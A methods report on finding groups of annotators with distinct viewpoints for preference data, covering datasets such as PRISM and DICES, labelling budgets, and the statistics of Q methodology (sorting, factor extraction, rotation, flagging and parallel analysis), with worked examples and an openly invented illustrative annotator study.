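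| PRISM | 1,500 | About 46 ratings, in 5 or 6 conversations | 1 | Stated priorities, reasons, written feedback, demographics | Comparing priorities with ratings; grouping by ratings only through a linking model |
| DICES-990 | 173 | About 410 | About 72 | Country, age group, gender, education | Grouping people directly, on safety only |
| OpinionQA, one survey | About 10,000 | About 73 | About 9,500 | Demographics | Grouping people directly by opinion, but not by their judgements of model answers |
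| Hate speech | 864 | About 43 | About 2 | Demographics | Grouping mostly through a linking model |

If DICES had assigned conversations at random, any two raters would both rate about 170 of them. In the hate speech data, two raters would share 0.1 items on average. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset has no designed overlap, and two people's ratings may differ because they asked about different things.

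PRISM also shows that a handful of conversations can reveal little about one person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as length, once from each random half of the person's conversations. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Participants still seemed to differ in lasting ways. For length, the standard deviation of the weights across people was 0.17, compared with an average weight of 0.23. A median of six conversations per person was enough to detect this variation in the population, but not to estimate a given person's weights reliably.

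Their simulations imply that the estimates for length from two such half-samples should correlate at about 0.044. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the amount of data, implies that each person would need about 60 conversations before lasting differences between people accounted for half the variation in these estimates. Fewer conversations should be needed if the pairs are designed to differ in one respect. Grouping people is also easier than estimating each person's weights separately, because data from one member of a group is evidence about the others.

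### Asking for priorities or observing choices

A developer can run a separate Q study with the annotators, cluster the labels already collected, or do both with some of the same people. In a Q study, people rank statements about how a model should behave, so it measures their stated priorities. Labels record people's choices between particular answers, and those choices are also influenced by things people don't think to mention.

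How well people's stated priorities match their ratings depends on how researchers measure the attributes of the replies. Chen and colleagues first used simple text measures, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality. With these measures, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not detectably reward more of it in their ratings. The average effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the reply, the average effect was 0.93 points. This suggests that stated priorities have some connection to ratings, but it can't show that people recognise the attribute in each reply, because the impressions summarise a whole model.

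Length had the strongest link to ratings of any feature, but the priorities survey didn't include it. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other things equal. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, but the survey's relative priorities didn't predict that weight. A Q-set that includes concrete statements about length, warnings and refusals should therefore match how people behave more closely than one made up only of abstract virtues.

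Abstract statements also hide disagreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), one researcher coded what PRISM's participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and no other value came up in more than 23%. But people who explained what they meant by it wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, some wanted claims supported by expert consensus, and some wanted peer-reviewed or fact-checked material. Others wanted facts even if they were unpopular, which could conflict with relying on expert consensus.

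If a Q-set contained only "The AI should be truthful", all these people might put it at the top and would appear to agree. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up that also sorted people's stated preferences into categories, has separate categories for factual truth, honesty, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints. A Q-set should separate them too, and the developer can write pairs of answers that differ in these ways, for instance one that gives the expert consensus and one that gives equal space to its critics.

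The 49% measures how many people mentioned truthfulness, not how many value it more than everyone else does. The responses averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two coders also agreed only moderately on a 10% sample (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The responses are best used as a source for writing statements.

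Importance ratings have a different weakness, which is that people rate nearly everything as important. PRISM's participants gave helpfulness an average of 90 out of 100, factuality 89 and fluency 87. Ranking makes people choose between these qualities, but it can't show whether someone cares strongly about all of them or about none.

Clustering existing labels costs almost nothing if they have annotator identifiers and enough overlap. Without identifiers, a Q study can still describe the annotators' viewpoints, but the developer can't match those viewpoints to the old labels and would have to collect new labels. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which is £10.50 per person before fees. At the same rate, a 45-minute sorting task would cost £6.75 per person, or about £400 for 60 people. Preparing the statements and interpreting the results would probably cost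 more than the participants' time.

If a developer can still reach the annotators, the best choice is usually to have a linked subsample of them do both tasks. Of the three options, only this one can show whether people with the same stated priorities also choose the same answers. The developer should pick the subsample at random, because volunteers may have stronger opinions. Half of the people should sort the statements before labelling and half afterwards, in case one task affects the other.

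### Reasons and annotators' own positions

The reasons people give for their choices help a developer interpret a group once it has been found. In PRISM, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing a reply. These ratings were much more consistent than the estimated weights, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between random halves of a person's conversations. The ratings closely tracked what people had perceived in the reply but were almost unrelated to its measurable features. Someone who says they chose a reply because it was informative may have been responding to its length.

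Arzberger and colleagues had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts, mark the words that had influenced them, and explain which parts of their own background had mattered. This produced details a demographic form would miss, since the relevant part of a person's background changed from one text to another. The process was also slow, with participants spending an average of 32 minutes on two rounds of judgement, including an introductory exercise. At £9 an hour, that comes to £2.40 per judgement. Some participants found the reflection emotionally demanding, and it prompted some to change their view. A developer who wants ordinary labels should collect them first, then ask a small sample for this kind of reflection.

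Researchers can also ask annotators about the choices that went into an answer. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sets out an answer's framing, assumptions and values as a series of decisions, each with alternatives. Annotators of controversial requests marked up these decisions and also ranked or rated four finished answers. This could show which decisions two annotators disagree on. But the study had only 15 participants across three fields and didn't test whether their responses formed groups.

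### Spreading a limited budget over people

Take again a project with 200 annotators, and suppose each gives 300 labels, for 60,000 in total. One reasonable division would be:

- 100 core pairs that everyone judges, for 20,000 labels;
- 20 repeats per person, for 4,000 labels;
- 180 further pairs per person with no overlap, for 36,000 labels.

A third of the budget then goes to the core set of shared items. The dataset covers fewer prompts as a result, but without the shared items the other labels would be very hard to group.

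The last part of the budget doesn't have to be split equally among people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has an AI model predict each person's labels from a profile and has the budget to replace only some of the predictions with real labels. The method estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be, using several other models as a reference. It then repeatedly picks the comparison where a real label would help most, with extra weight for people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly and for any group the developer has chosen to prioritise.

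The method scores how accurately the labels represent each person, up to a maximum of 1. In the main setting that favours poorly represented people, someone at 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone at 0.9, for the same expected improvement. Being in the priority group also doubles a person's weight. Models trained on real labels for 20% of comparisons and AI labels for the rest closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. These training tests used synthetic personas whose "true" labels already existed in a dataset, so the results don't show how well the method works with tired or inconsistent annotators.

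Ding and colleagues designed the method to represent known individuals accurately, but searching for viewpoints in the data it produces would be risky because four out of five labels would be the AI model's guesses. If the model predicts the same labels for people whose profiles show the same age and country, a clustering algorithm will find a group that exists only in those predictions. The developer should collect every label in the core set from people, look for viewpoints there, and use AI-predicted labels only for later training.

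## Running a Q study, from statements to viewpoints

In ordinary factor analysis, a researcher gives many people several tests and correlates the tests, for instance to see whether people who do well at vocabulary also do well at arithmetic. *Technique of Factor Analysis* (Stephenson, 1935), a letter to *Nature*, proposed having people rate a set of essays, pictures or other items, then correlating the people instead. This approach became Q methodology. The correlation between two people measures how alike their whole rankings are. Nine people produce 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 correlations, and factor analysis condenses these into a few typical rankings, called factors. Each factor may represent a shared viewpoint.

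### Choosing statements and participants

A Q study starts from the full range of things people say about a topic, which Q researchers call the concourse. They gather statements from interviews, news reports, online discussions and earlier research, then choose a smaller set of these statements, the Q-set, for participants to rank. A typical Q-set has 40 to 80 statements according to *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives* (Zabala and Pascual, 2016), and 30 to 60 according to *Using Q Methodology to Investigate Subjective Views and Beliefs* (McLain, 2026).

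The Q-set has to cover the range of opinion, because participants can't express a view that none of the statements touches. Brown (1993), in *A Primer on Q Methodology*, suggests sorting the collected statements into a table of categories and taking the same number from each cell. With two kinds of statement and three schools of thought, eight statements per cell make a Q-set of 48. The categories are only there to ensure coverage, since a participant may understand a statement differently from the researcher who categorised it. In Brown's example, adding up scores by category would have missed one viewpoint, because it favoured neither of the two categories on average even though its ranking of the statements was distinctive.

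Researchers choose participants for the variety of their opinions and don't try to represent a population. McLain says 20 to 60 people is usual, but other advice differs. *Q Methodology in the COVID-19 Era* (Alanazi, Wharrad and colleagues, 2021) lists several rules of thumb, including 40 to 60 people or one person for every two statements, along with an objection that such rules come from ordinary factor analysis and don't apply to Q studies. Because researchers pick people for variety, the share of participants who hold a viewpoint is a poor guide to how common it is among everyone else. A developer who wants to know that has to measure it separately.

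### Sorting and interviewing

Participants first read all the statements and divide them into three piles: agree, disagree and everything else. They then place the statements in a grid with columns running from "most disagree" to "most agree". The completed grid is called a Q-sort. The grid usually has a forced distribution, which fixes how many statements go in each column, with the fewest at the two ends.

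In the Lipset data, a textbook example that anyone can download from the *Q Study Archive*, nine people sorted 33 statements about democratic values. Stephenson based the statements on a study by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. The grid ran from −4 to +4, and its nine columns held 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 statements. Only two statements could go in the top column, so participants had to choose between things they valued, a choice that PRISM's importance ratings didn't require.

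After the sort, the researcher asks participants to explain their choices, starting with the statements at the two ends. Brown adds that statements in the middle can also be revealing, because a person may have found them surprisingly unimportant. Annotators often work remotely, which makes it hard to interview them immediately. In an online study of physiotherapists in Saudi Arabia, Alanazi and colleagues replaced the interview with written questions straight after the sort, while people still remembered their reasons. The participants they spoke to found the format convenient, but one stressed that online instructions must be especially clear. The evaluation was based on five interviews, two of them with Q researchers.

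### Correlating people

A forced distribution makes the correlation easy to calculate, because every Q-sort has the same average and the same spread. For each statement, take the difference D between the columns where two people put it. Then

r = 1 − (sum of D²) / (2S)

where S is the sum of the squared column values in one sort. Brown works through a case with 20 statements, where S is 66 and the squared differences add up to 220. The correlation is 1 − 220/132, or −0.67, so each person tended to reject what the other endorsed.

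In the Lipset grid, S is 160. Two people who placed 32 of the 33 statements one column apart would have a correlation of 1 − 32/320 = 0.90. Small differences in placement therefore have little effect on the correlation, but moving one statement from one end of the grid to the other adds 64 to the sum of squared differences and lowers the correlation by 0.2.

### Extracting and rotating factors

The researcher next extracts factors from the table of correlations. The most widely available method is principal components analysis, which finds the combination of Q-sorts that accounts for the most variance in the data, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their Q-sort and that factor.

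Many Q researchers prefer the centroid method, which maximises the sum of the loadings, to principal components analysis, which maximises the sum of their squares. The centroid method probably became popular because it was easy to calculate by hand, according to *An Overview of the Statistical Techniques in Q Methodology* (Akhtar-Danesh, 2016). The choice usually makes little difference. On the Lipset data, Zabala and Pascual found that loadings from the two methods differed by 0.08 on average.

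A factor's eigenvalue is the sum of its squared loadings, and dividing it by the number of people gives the share of variance the factor explains. One common rule keeps factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning they explain more variance than one person's sort would on average. Another keeps factors that at least two or three people clearly represent. The two rules can select different factors, and meeting either one does not prove that a viewpoint is real.

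The raw factors are often hard to interpret because most people load on the first one. Researchers therefore rotate them. If a person's loadings on two factors are a and b, turning the axes through an angle θ changes the loadings to

a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ

Brown shows why someone might rotate factors by hand. He made ten Q-sorts of statements about Q methodology itself, one for his own view and nine for how he thought other people or schools of thought would sort them. He suspected that two of these, labelled Martin and Kerlinger, shared a view. Martin's loadings on two factors were 0.15 and 0.78, and Kerlinger's were 0.50 and 0.47, so the connection wasn't obvious. After he rotated the factors by about 70 degrees, both sorts loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.79 and 0.13 for Martin and 0.62 and −0.31 for Kerlinger.

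Rotation leaves the sum of each person's squared loadings unchanged, so every angle fits the data equally well. Varimax, the most common automatic method, chooses the angle that pushes loadings towards high or near-zero values. Brown values rotation by hand as a way to explore a hunch, while Akhtar-Danesh objects that other researchers could not reproduce the result. Varimax is the safer choice for a developer, who may have to justify the groups to people who don't share the hunch. In Brown's example, varimax would have produced essentially the same factors.

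### Who represents each factor

Researchers don't use every Q-sort to work out what a factor stands for. They select those that represent it clearly, a step known as flagging. The usual automatic procedure flags a person for a factor if two conditions hold:

- the loading, ignoring its sign, is greater than 1.96/√N, where N is the number of statements;
- the squared loading is greater than the sum of the person's squared loadings on all the other factors.

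The first condition rules out loadings that could easily arise by chance. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of N statements has a standard error of about 1/√N, so a loading is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96/√N from zero. A stricter version replaces 1.96 with 2.58, for the 1% level. With 33 statements, the thresholds are 0.341 and 0.449.

The second condition rules out people who are divided between factors. Someone with loadings of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30 passes the first condition on two factors but defines neither, because even the largest squared loading (0.30) is less than the sum of the other two squares (0.34).

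Zabala and Pascual obtained these Lipset loadings with principal components and varimax. The last column, calculated from the loadings, gives each person's weight in the next step.

| Person | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Flagged for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US1 | 0.19 | 0.77 | −0.17 | 2 | 1.89 |
| US2 | −0.07 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 2 | 2.67 |
| US3 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 1 | 2.36 |
| US4 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.99 |
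| JP5 | −0.83 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1 | −2.67 |
| CA6 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.88 | 3 | 3.90 |
| UK7 | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.74 | 3 | 1.64 |
| US8 | −0.09 | 0.66 | −0.17 | 2 | 1.17 |
| FR9 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.45 | 3 | −0.56 |

The three factors explain 23%, 22% and 19% of the variance, or 64% together. Most people clearly fit one factor. US3, for example, loads at 0.81 on factor 1 and close to zero on the others. UK7's loading of −0.35 on factor 2 passes the looser threshold, but the squared loading on factor 3 is 0.55, compared with 0.14 for the other two factors combined.

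FR9 is the borderline case. Its loading of −0.45 on factor 3 comfortably clears the usual 5% threshold. It also meets the second condition, since its squared loading on factor 3 (0.20) is greater than the sum of its other two squared loadings (0.07), so the automatic procedure flags it. At the stricter 1% level, the threshold is 0.449, and a loading that rounds to 0.45 could lie on either side. FR9's three squared loadings add up to only 0.27, compared with 0.83 for CA6, so the three factors leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in FR9's ranking unexplained. FR9's place was also among the least stable when Zabala and Pascual repeated the analysis on resampled data.

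JP5 has the strongest loading on factor 1, but it is negative (−0.83), which means JP5 ranked the statements in nearly the opposite order to US3 and US4. Both conditions ignore the sign, so the software flags JP5 for a viewpoint that JP5 rejects and uses the reversed ranking as evidence of what factor 1 stands for. When this happens, the flagging code, *R/qflag.R* (2023), prints a warning with advice to check the flags by hand.

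Factors with two opposed ends are common. *Q Methodology as the Foundation for a Science of Subjectivity* (Brown, 1994) describes a seminar in which 23 students ranked 27 policy problems by how much each interested them. One factor had drugs, illegal immigration and gun control at one end, and unemployment, poverty and animal rights at the other. Students at opposite ends shared a factor but wanted to study very different problems.

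When several people load at each end of a factor, a researcher can treat the ends as separate viewpoints. Brown did this in the study of Q methodology, and the two resulting rankings had a correlation of −0.88. They were nearly mirror images, but reversing one to get the other would have misplaced some statements. In the Lipset data, only JP5 is at the negative end of factor 1, and one person is too few to establish a second viewpoint. The researcher can either keep JP5's reversed sort or define factor 1 by US3 and US4 only.

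A developer who forms clusters from the flags alone, ignoring the sign, would group JP5 with US3 and US4, then train one reward model on labels from people who want opposite things.

### From flagged sorts to a typical ranking

The next step combines the flagged sorts into one ranking for each factor. A person with loading f gets the weight

w = f / (1 − f²)

which rises steeply as the loading approaches 1. A loading of 0.82 gives a weight of 2.50, and 0.93 gives 6.88. The researcher multiplies each person's column value for a statement by that person's weight and adds up the results. In Brown's example, five flagged people with weights of 2.50, 1.50, 6.88, 2.67 and 2.85 put one statement at +3, +2, +2, +3 and +3, for a total of about 41. They put another at −2, −2, −2, −3 and −2, for a total of about −35.

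JP5's weight on factor 1 is negative, so that person's ranking counts in reverse. Placing a statement at −4 adds 10.7 to its total on that factor. CA6 accounts for 64% of the total absolute weight on factor 3 and FR9 for 9%, so factor 3 is largely CA6's ranking.

The researcher then converts the totals into z-scores, which give each statement's distance from the factor's average in standard deviations, and places the statements back into the original grid in order of z-score. For Lipset factor 1, this puts statements 1 and 32 at +4 and statements 7 and 10 at −4. The completed grid shows how a perfectly typical holder of the viewpoint would have sorted the statements.

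### Where the viewpoints differ

To decide whether two factors really differ on a statement, researchers need an estimate of how precise the z-scores are. They start from the composite reliability of each factor,

r = 0.8p / (1 + 0.8(p − 1))

where p is the number of flagged sorts. The 0.8 is a conventional value for the correlation between two sorts by the same person, and researchers seldom measure it in their own study. The standard error of a score is then

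SE = s√(1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 1 for z-scores. Two factors differ on a statement at the 5% level if the gap between their z-scores is greater than

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For the 1% level, 2.58 replaces 1.96. A distinguishing statement is one on which a factor differs from all the others, and a consensus statement is one on which no two factors differ.

Each Lipset factor has three flagged sorts, so its reliability is 2.4/2.6 = 0.92 and its standard error is 0.28. The gap between a statement's scores on two factors must therefore exceed 0.77 to be significant at the 5% level, or 1.01 at the 1% level. A gap of 0.77 is about 1.7 columns in the Lipset grid, close to Brown's rule of thumb that a difference of two columns is significant.

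The following statements, from the results in Zabala (2014), in *qmethod*, which introduces a free software package for Q studies, show the possible outcomes.

| Statement | Column in factors 1, 2, 3 | Gap 1–2 | Gap 1–3 | Gap 2–3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4, −2, +1 | 2.34 | 1.19 | 1.15 | Distinguishes all three |
| 16 | −3, −4, +4 | 0.06 | 3.23 | 3.17 | Distinguishes factor 3 |
| 12 | +1, 0, −1 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.19 | Separates only 1 from 3 |
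| 14 | −2, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.09 | Consensus |
| 20 | −1, −1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.51 | Consensus |

Of the 33 statements, 5 distinguish all three factors, 20 distinguish one, 6 separate only some pairs, and 2 are consensus statements. Statement 14 counts as consensus because its largest gap falls 0.02 short of the threshold, which is weak evidence that people agree about it. Even a genuine consensus may reflect common ground, ambiguous wording, or a taboo subject on which nobody wants to take a position (Zabala and Pascual).

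The borderline flag on FR9 also affects these results. Without it, factor 3 would have two flagged sorts and a reliability of 0.89, and the threshold between factors 1 and 3 would rise to 0.85. If the scores stayed the same, three statements with gaps of 0.77 or 0.78 would no longer separate the two factors. The formulas depend on the number of flagged people but not on how closely they agree.

### Interpreting a factor

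Researchers interpret a factor by reading its whole grid, paying particular attention to the statements at the ends and those that distinguish it from the other factors. They compare this reading with what the flagged participants said in interviews, then name the viewpoint and describe it in writing.

A statement's position has meaning only relative to the others. Brown describes a study of attitudes to animal experiments that found three viewpoints, which he called Absolutist, Scientific and Humanist. The statement "I could not kill or hurt any living creature needlessly" was at +3 for the Scientific view and +4 for the Humanist view, but at 0 for the Absolutists, who believed that animals have absolute rights. The Absolutists had given their top positions to attacks on animal research and the people who do it, and they were dismayed when they saw the result. A developer who read the 0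 as indifference to animal suffering would have badly misunderstood them.

All three groups in the same study wanted alternatives to animal experiments, though for different reasons, and rejected the claim that animal research is ethically required. Only two people defined the Scientific viewpoint, one of them a career researcher who had studied apes and monkeys. Two people can be enough to show that a viewpoint exists, but the details of its ranking may depend heavily on those two individuals.

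### An illustrative design for annotators

This design is an illustration, and its results are invented. It uses the earlier project with 200 annotators who all label the same 100 core pairs.

**Statements.** The developer collects opinions about how an AI assistant should answer from interviews with annotators, the reasons they gave for past labels, and the written wishes of PRISM's participants. Six themes with two sides each, and four statements per side, make a Q-set of 48. Here is one statement from each side:

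| Theme | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Candour or tact | If my plan is bad, the assistant should tell me straight away. | The assistant should point out what is good about my work before it criticizes it. |
| Refusal or autonomy | The assistant should refuse if the answer could help someone hurt another person, even if most people ask out of curiosity. | An adult who asks about a dangerous hobby should get a full answer. |
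| Warnings | Answers about health should always suggest seeing a doctor. | Warnings I didn't ask for are patronising. |
| Disputed questions | The assistant should tell me what most experts think. | The assistant should explain every main side and let me decide. |
| Uncertainty | I would rather hear "I don't know" than a guess. | A good guess is more useful than a list of doubts. |
| Length | A short answer is better, even if it leaves things out. | I am happy to read a long answer if it is thorough. |

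A participant can agree with both sides, since they are not exact opposites. Someone might want blunt criticism of a business plan but a gentle answer about a bereavement, so the four statements on each side should cover different situations.

**Participants.** Sixty annotators take part. Suppose ten people, 5% of the pool, share a viewpoint. If the developer drew all 60 participants at random, there would be a 14% chance of including fewer than two of those ten. It is better to draw 45 at random and choose the other 15 from annotators whose labels on the core pairs differ most from the majority's. The developer should record how each participant was chosen, because only the random 45 can be used to estimate how common a viewpoint is.

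**Grid.** The columns run from −4 to +4 and hold 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 statements.

**Instruction.** Participants read the following text:

> Think of the AI assistant you would want for your own everyday use. Read all 48 statements and sort them into three piles: agree, disagree, and neutral or unsure. Then place every statement in the grid, from the three you most disagree with to the three you most agree with. There are no right answers, and you can move statements until you are happy with the result.

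They then explain in writing why they placed the six statements at the ends, and say whether any statement was unclear or any important opinion was missing.

The sorting instruction should match the question annotators answer when they label. If the labelling guidelines ask which answer would be better for most users, asking annotators to sort statements by what they want from their own assistant measures something else. People can sort the same statements more than once, under different instructions. Brown describes a policy analyst who sorted a set of problems by personal interest, by urgency and by how sensitive the authorities would find them. An annotator could sort once for a personal assistant and once for an assistant that everyone has to share.

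**Output.** Suppose the analysis returns three factors. The developer flags people using the stricter 1% threshold, which is 0.37 with 48 statements. The results for four annotators might look like this:

| Annotator | Factor A | Factor B | Factor C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Flagged for A |
| 31 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.32 | Not flagged: divided between factors |
| 47 | −0.58 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Flagged for A, at the opposite end |
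| 8 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Not flagged: no loading above 0.37 |

Nineteen annotators load positively on factor A and are flagged for it, 3 are at its opposite end, 15 define B and 5 define C. The developer leaves the 3 opposed annotators out of A's ranking and reads their explanations separately. The other 18 annotators do not clearly represent any factor, and a developer who trains on these viewpoints will still have to decide how to treat them.

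The typical rankings might include these positions:

| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If my plan is bad, the assistant should tell me straight away. | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Answers about health should always suggest seeing a doctor. | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| The assistant should explain every main side and let me decide. | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| I would rather hear "I don't know" than a guess. | +2 | +2 | +2 |

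People who hold viewpoint A want blunt answers without warnings, those who hold B want a careful and considerate assistant, and those who hold C mainly want to make up their own minds. A has 19 flagged sorts and B has 15, so a gap of only 0.34 between a statement's z-scores in the two viewpoints is significant, less than half the Lipset threshold. Many statements will therefore count as distinguishing, and the developer should concentrate on those with large gaps.

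The rankings also predict how these people will label. Annotators flagged for A and B should choose differently between two equally long core answers when one criticizes a plan bluntly and the other gently. Those flagged for C should favour an answer that sets out several positions over one that reports only the expert consensus. If the flagged groups label such pairs alike, the developer has found viewpoints about assistants in general that don't carry over to the choices used in training.

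## What the statistics of Q methodology assume

A Q analysis returns factors from any set of sorts, even random ones. Whether a factor represents a shared viewpoint depends on assumptions about the sorting task, the participants and the mathematics. Critics and defenders of Q methodology have debated most of these assumptions, usually for social research. Some matter more than others to a developer who plans to train a model on the results.

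### The grid discards overall strength of feeling

Because everyone fills the same columns, someone who accepts all the statements and someone who rejects them all will produce the same Q-sort if they rank the statements in the same order. More generally, if one person's agreement with each statement is x and another's is a + bx, with b greater than 0, their sorts are identical. The grid discards a, the person's general readiness to agree, and b, how sharply they distinguish between statements. Letting people put any number of statements in each column alone wouldn't fix this, because the correlation between two sorts also ignores a and b.

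In the earlier 48-statement design, an annotator who agrees with 40 statements has to put at least 12 of them in the negative columns. *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, a Q study of flood management, points out that a negative position doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. The three piles that participants make before using the grid show how large the problem is. If two annotators have similar sorts but one put 40 statements in the "agree" pile and the other put 8, they share an order of priorities but not an attitude. The developer should record the size of each pile, because the standard analysis doesn't use it.

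*Stakeholders' Perceptions of the Nature-Based Healing Industry in South Korea* gives the usual defence of a forced grid, which is that it makes people judge each statement against the others instead of in isolation. That is a good reason to use one for studying priorities. *The socio-psychological factors affecting the voting behaviour of the postgraduate politics students* repeats another common claim, that the shape of the grid doesn't affect the results. This is nearly true. If someone ranked the 33 Lipset statements from first to last, their ranking would correlate at 0.99 with the same statements placed in the grid.

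### A viewpoint missing from the statements cannot appear

Suppose some annotators care most about whether answers respect their religion, and the Q-set doesn't mention religion. They will sort the statements on other grounds, so their sorts may look like everyone else's. The risk of missing a viewpoint this way is greatest when the people writing the statements have different backgrounds from the annotators, or when the statements come only from explanations of past labels, which cover only the subjects of past prompts.

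The researcher also partly decides which disagreements can become factors by choosing how many statements each theme gets. Suppose two groups rank everything identically except the statements about warnings, where each group puts at +2 what the other puts at −2. With four statements on each side of the question, as in the 48-statement design, sorts from the two groups have a correlation of 0.72. With one on each side, the correlation is 0.93, and the analysis would almost certainly merge the groups.

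A low communality may be a sign that a viewpoint is missing. Communality is the sum of a person's squared loadings, and it measures how much of their sort the factors explain. Careless sorting also lowers it, so the developer would need a second sort from the same person to tell which is the cause. But the annotators who care about religion could have high communalities, because they may sort the available statements as others do. The developer would then discover their viewpoint only by asking participants what was missing.

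Q researchers defend their statements as a varied sample of what people say. Sorting the statements into a table of categories helps them cover every category they have thought of, but not others. *The Role of Multistakeholder Platforms in Environmental Governance*, a Q study from Zambia, acknowledges that a Q-set can depend too heavily on the researcher's own knowledge and opinions.

### Factors are directions, not groups

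People can resemble a factor to any degree, and they can resemble two factors or none. The Zambian study flagged only 25 of its 42 sorts on its three factors, so a developer who turned those factors into clusters would leave 40% of the participants without a cluster.

Conversely, flagging can create groups where none exist. Suppose annotators' views form a continuous range, with loadings of 0.7 cos θ on factor 1 and 0.7 sin θ on factor 2, and θ spread evenly from 0° to 90°. Varimax would leave the axes at the two ends of this range. With only two factors, the standard rule would flag each person on the factor where their loading is larger, unless the two loadings were exactly equal. Someone at 44° would count towards factor 1 and someone at 46° towards factor 2. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.49 between these two people's sorts, but only 0.35 between the sorts of people at 44° and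 0°, who are both flagged on factor 1.

In a plot of the loadings, the difficulty would appear as an unbroken arc of points instead of separate clumps. Akhtar-Danesh recommends that software let a sort count towards more than one factor. He also doubts that real viewpoints are ever completely uncorrelated, though varimax requires uncorrelated factors.

Defenders of Q would mostly agree with this warning. *More Than Just a Research Tool* (Brown, 2016) lists the association of Stephenson's work with cluster analysis among the misunderstandings by eminent statisticians. The mistake is to use factors as clusters, which a developer may want to do.

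### The number of factors is a choice

The rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 comes from a result about the true correlations between variables, according to slides from Psychometrika, a journal of psychological statistics. If people's sorts are truly unrelated, every eigenvalue is exactly 1. But in a study with a limited number of statements, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. About half the factors in random data will pass the rule, according to *Finding the magic number*, an article from the British Psychological Society.

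For n random sorts of N statements, the largest eigenvalue is approximately

(1 + √(n/N))²

If 35 people sorted 140 statements at random, the largest eigenvalue should be about (1 + √0.25)² = 2.25, according to the theory of large random matrices. The same theory gives the expected number of eigenvalues above 1.

| Random sorts | Statements | Largest eigenvalue, approximately | Factors with an eigenvalue above 1 |
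|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 140 | 2.25 | 16 |
| 20 | 48 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 60 | 48 | 4.5 | 23 |

The other usual checks do little to guard against noise. *Educator perspectives on costs and cost-conscious decision-making in health professions education* kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, then checked that these factors together explained more than 35% of the variance. In the first example in the table, all 16 factors are noise, yet they would explain about 66% of the variance. The typical loading on the largest factor would be 0.25, well above the 5% significance threshold of 0.17, so about half the random sorts would appear to load on it significantly. The threshold is meant for comparing sorts with a ranking chosen in advance, but the analysis builds the factor from those same sorts.

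Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. Held wrote a version for Q-sorts, which works as follows:

1. Fill the study's own grid at random, once for each participant.
2. Correlate these random sorts and extract their eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. For the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on, find the value that 95% of the random datasets stay below.

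The researcher then keeps the leading factors whose real eigenvalues are above these thresholds.

A common objection is that a viewpoint can be real even if few participants hold it, while its eigenvalue depends on how many of them the researcher happened to recruit. The mathematics supports this. Suppose k people's sorts correlate at ρ with each other and not at all with anyone else's. In large datasets, their eigenvalue stands out from the noise only if (k − 1)ρ is greater than √(n/N). With n = 60 sorts of N = 48 statements, that threshold is 1.12, so a viewpoint shared by four people with a correlation of 0.5 would stand out, but one shared by three would not. Nor would one shared by two people with a correlation of 0.6, even though fewer than 1 in 100 sets of 60 random sorts would contain a pair that similar.

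Parallel analysis therefore guards well against finding viewpoints that don't exist, but it can miss small ones. A developer should use it to decide which factors to keep for training, and treat a smaller factor as a reason to recruit more people who might share it. The eigenvalue rule alone is too lenient. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), a study of user-experience professionals, kept five factors under this rule, including one with a single defining sort, although it cites the usual minimum of two.

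### Rotation changes the picture but not the fit

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Braswell (2016) compares rotation to turning a glass ball with an insect inside. Turning the ball changes the view without changing the insect, so he argues that the researcher should choose the rotation that most helps interpretation.

The comparison is accurate in that rotation doesn't change the distance between any two people's points. But rotation does change which people the analysis flags for each factor. Someone with loadings of 0.6 and 0.3 counts towards factor 1. Turning the axes 30 degrees one way changes the loadings to 0.67 and −0.04. Turning them 30 degrees the other way instead gives 0.37 and 0.56, so the person counts towards factor 2. Since the flagged sorts determine each factor's typical ranking, that ranking can change too.

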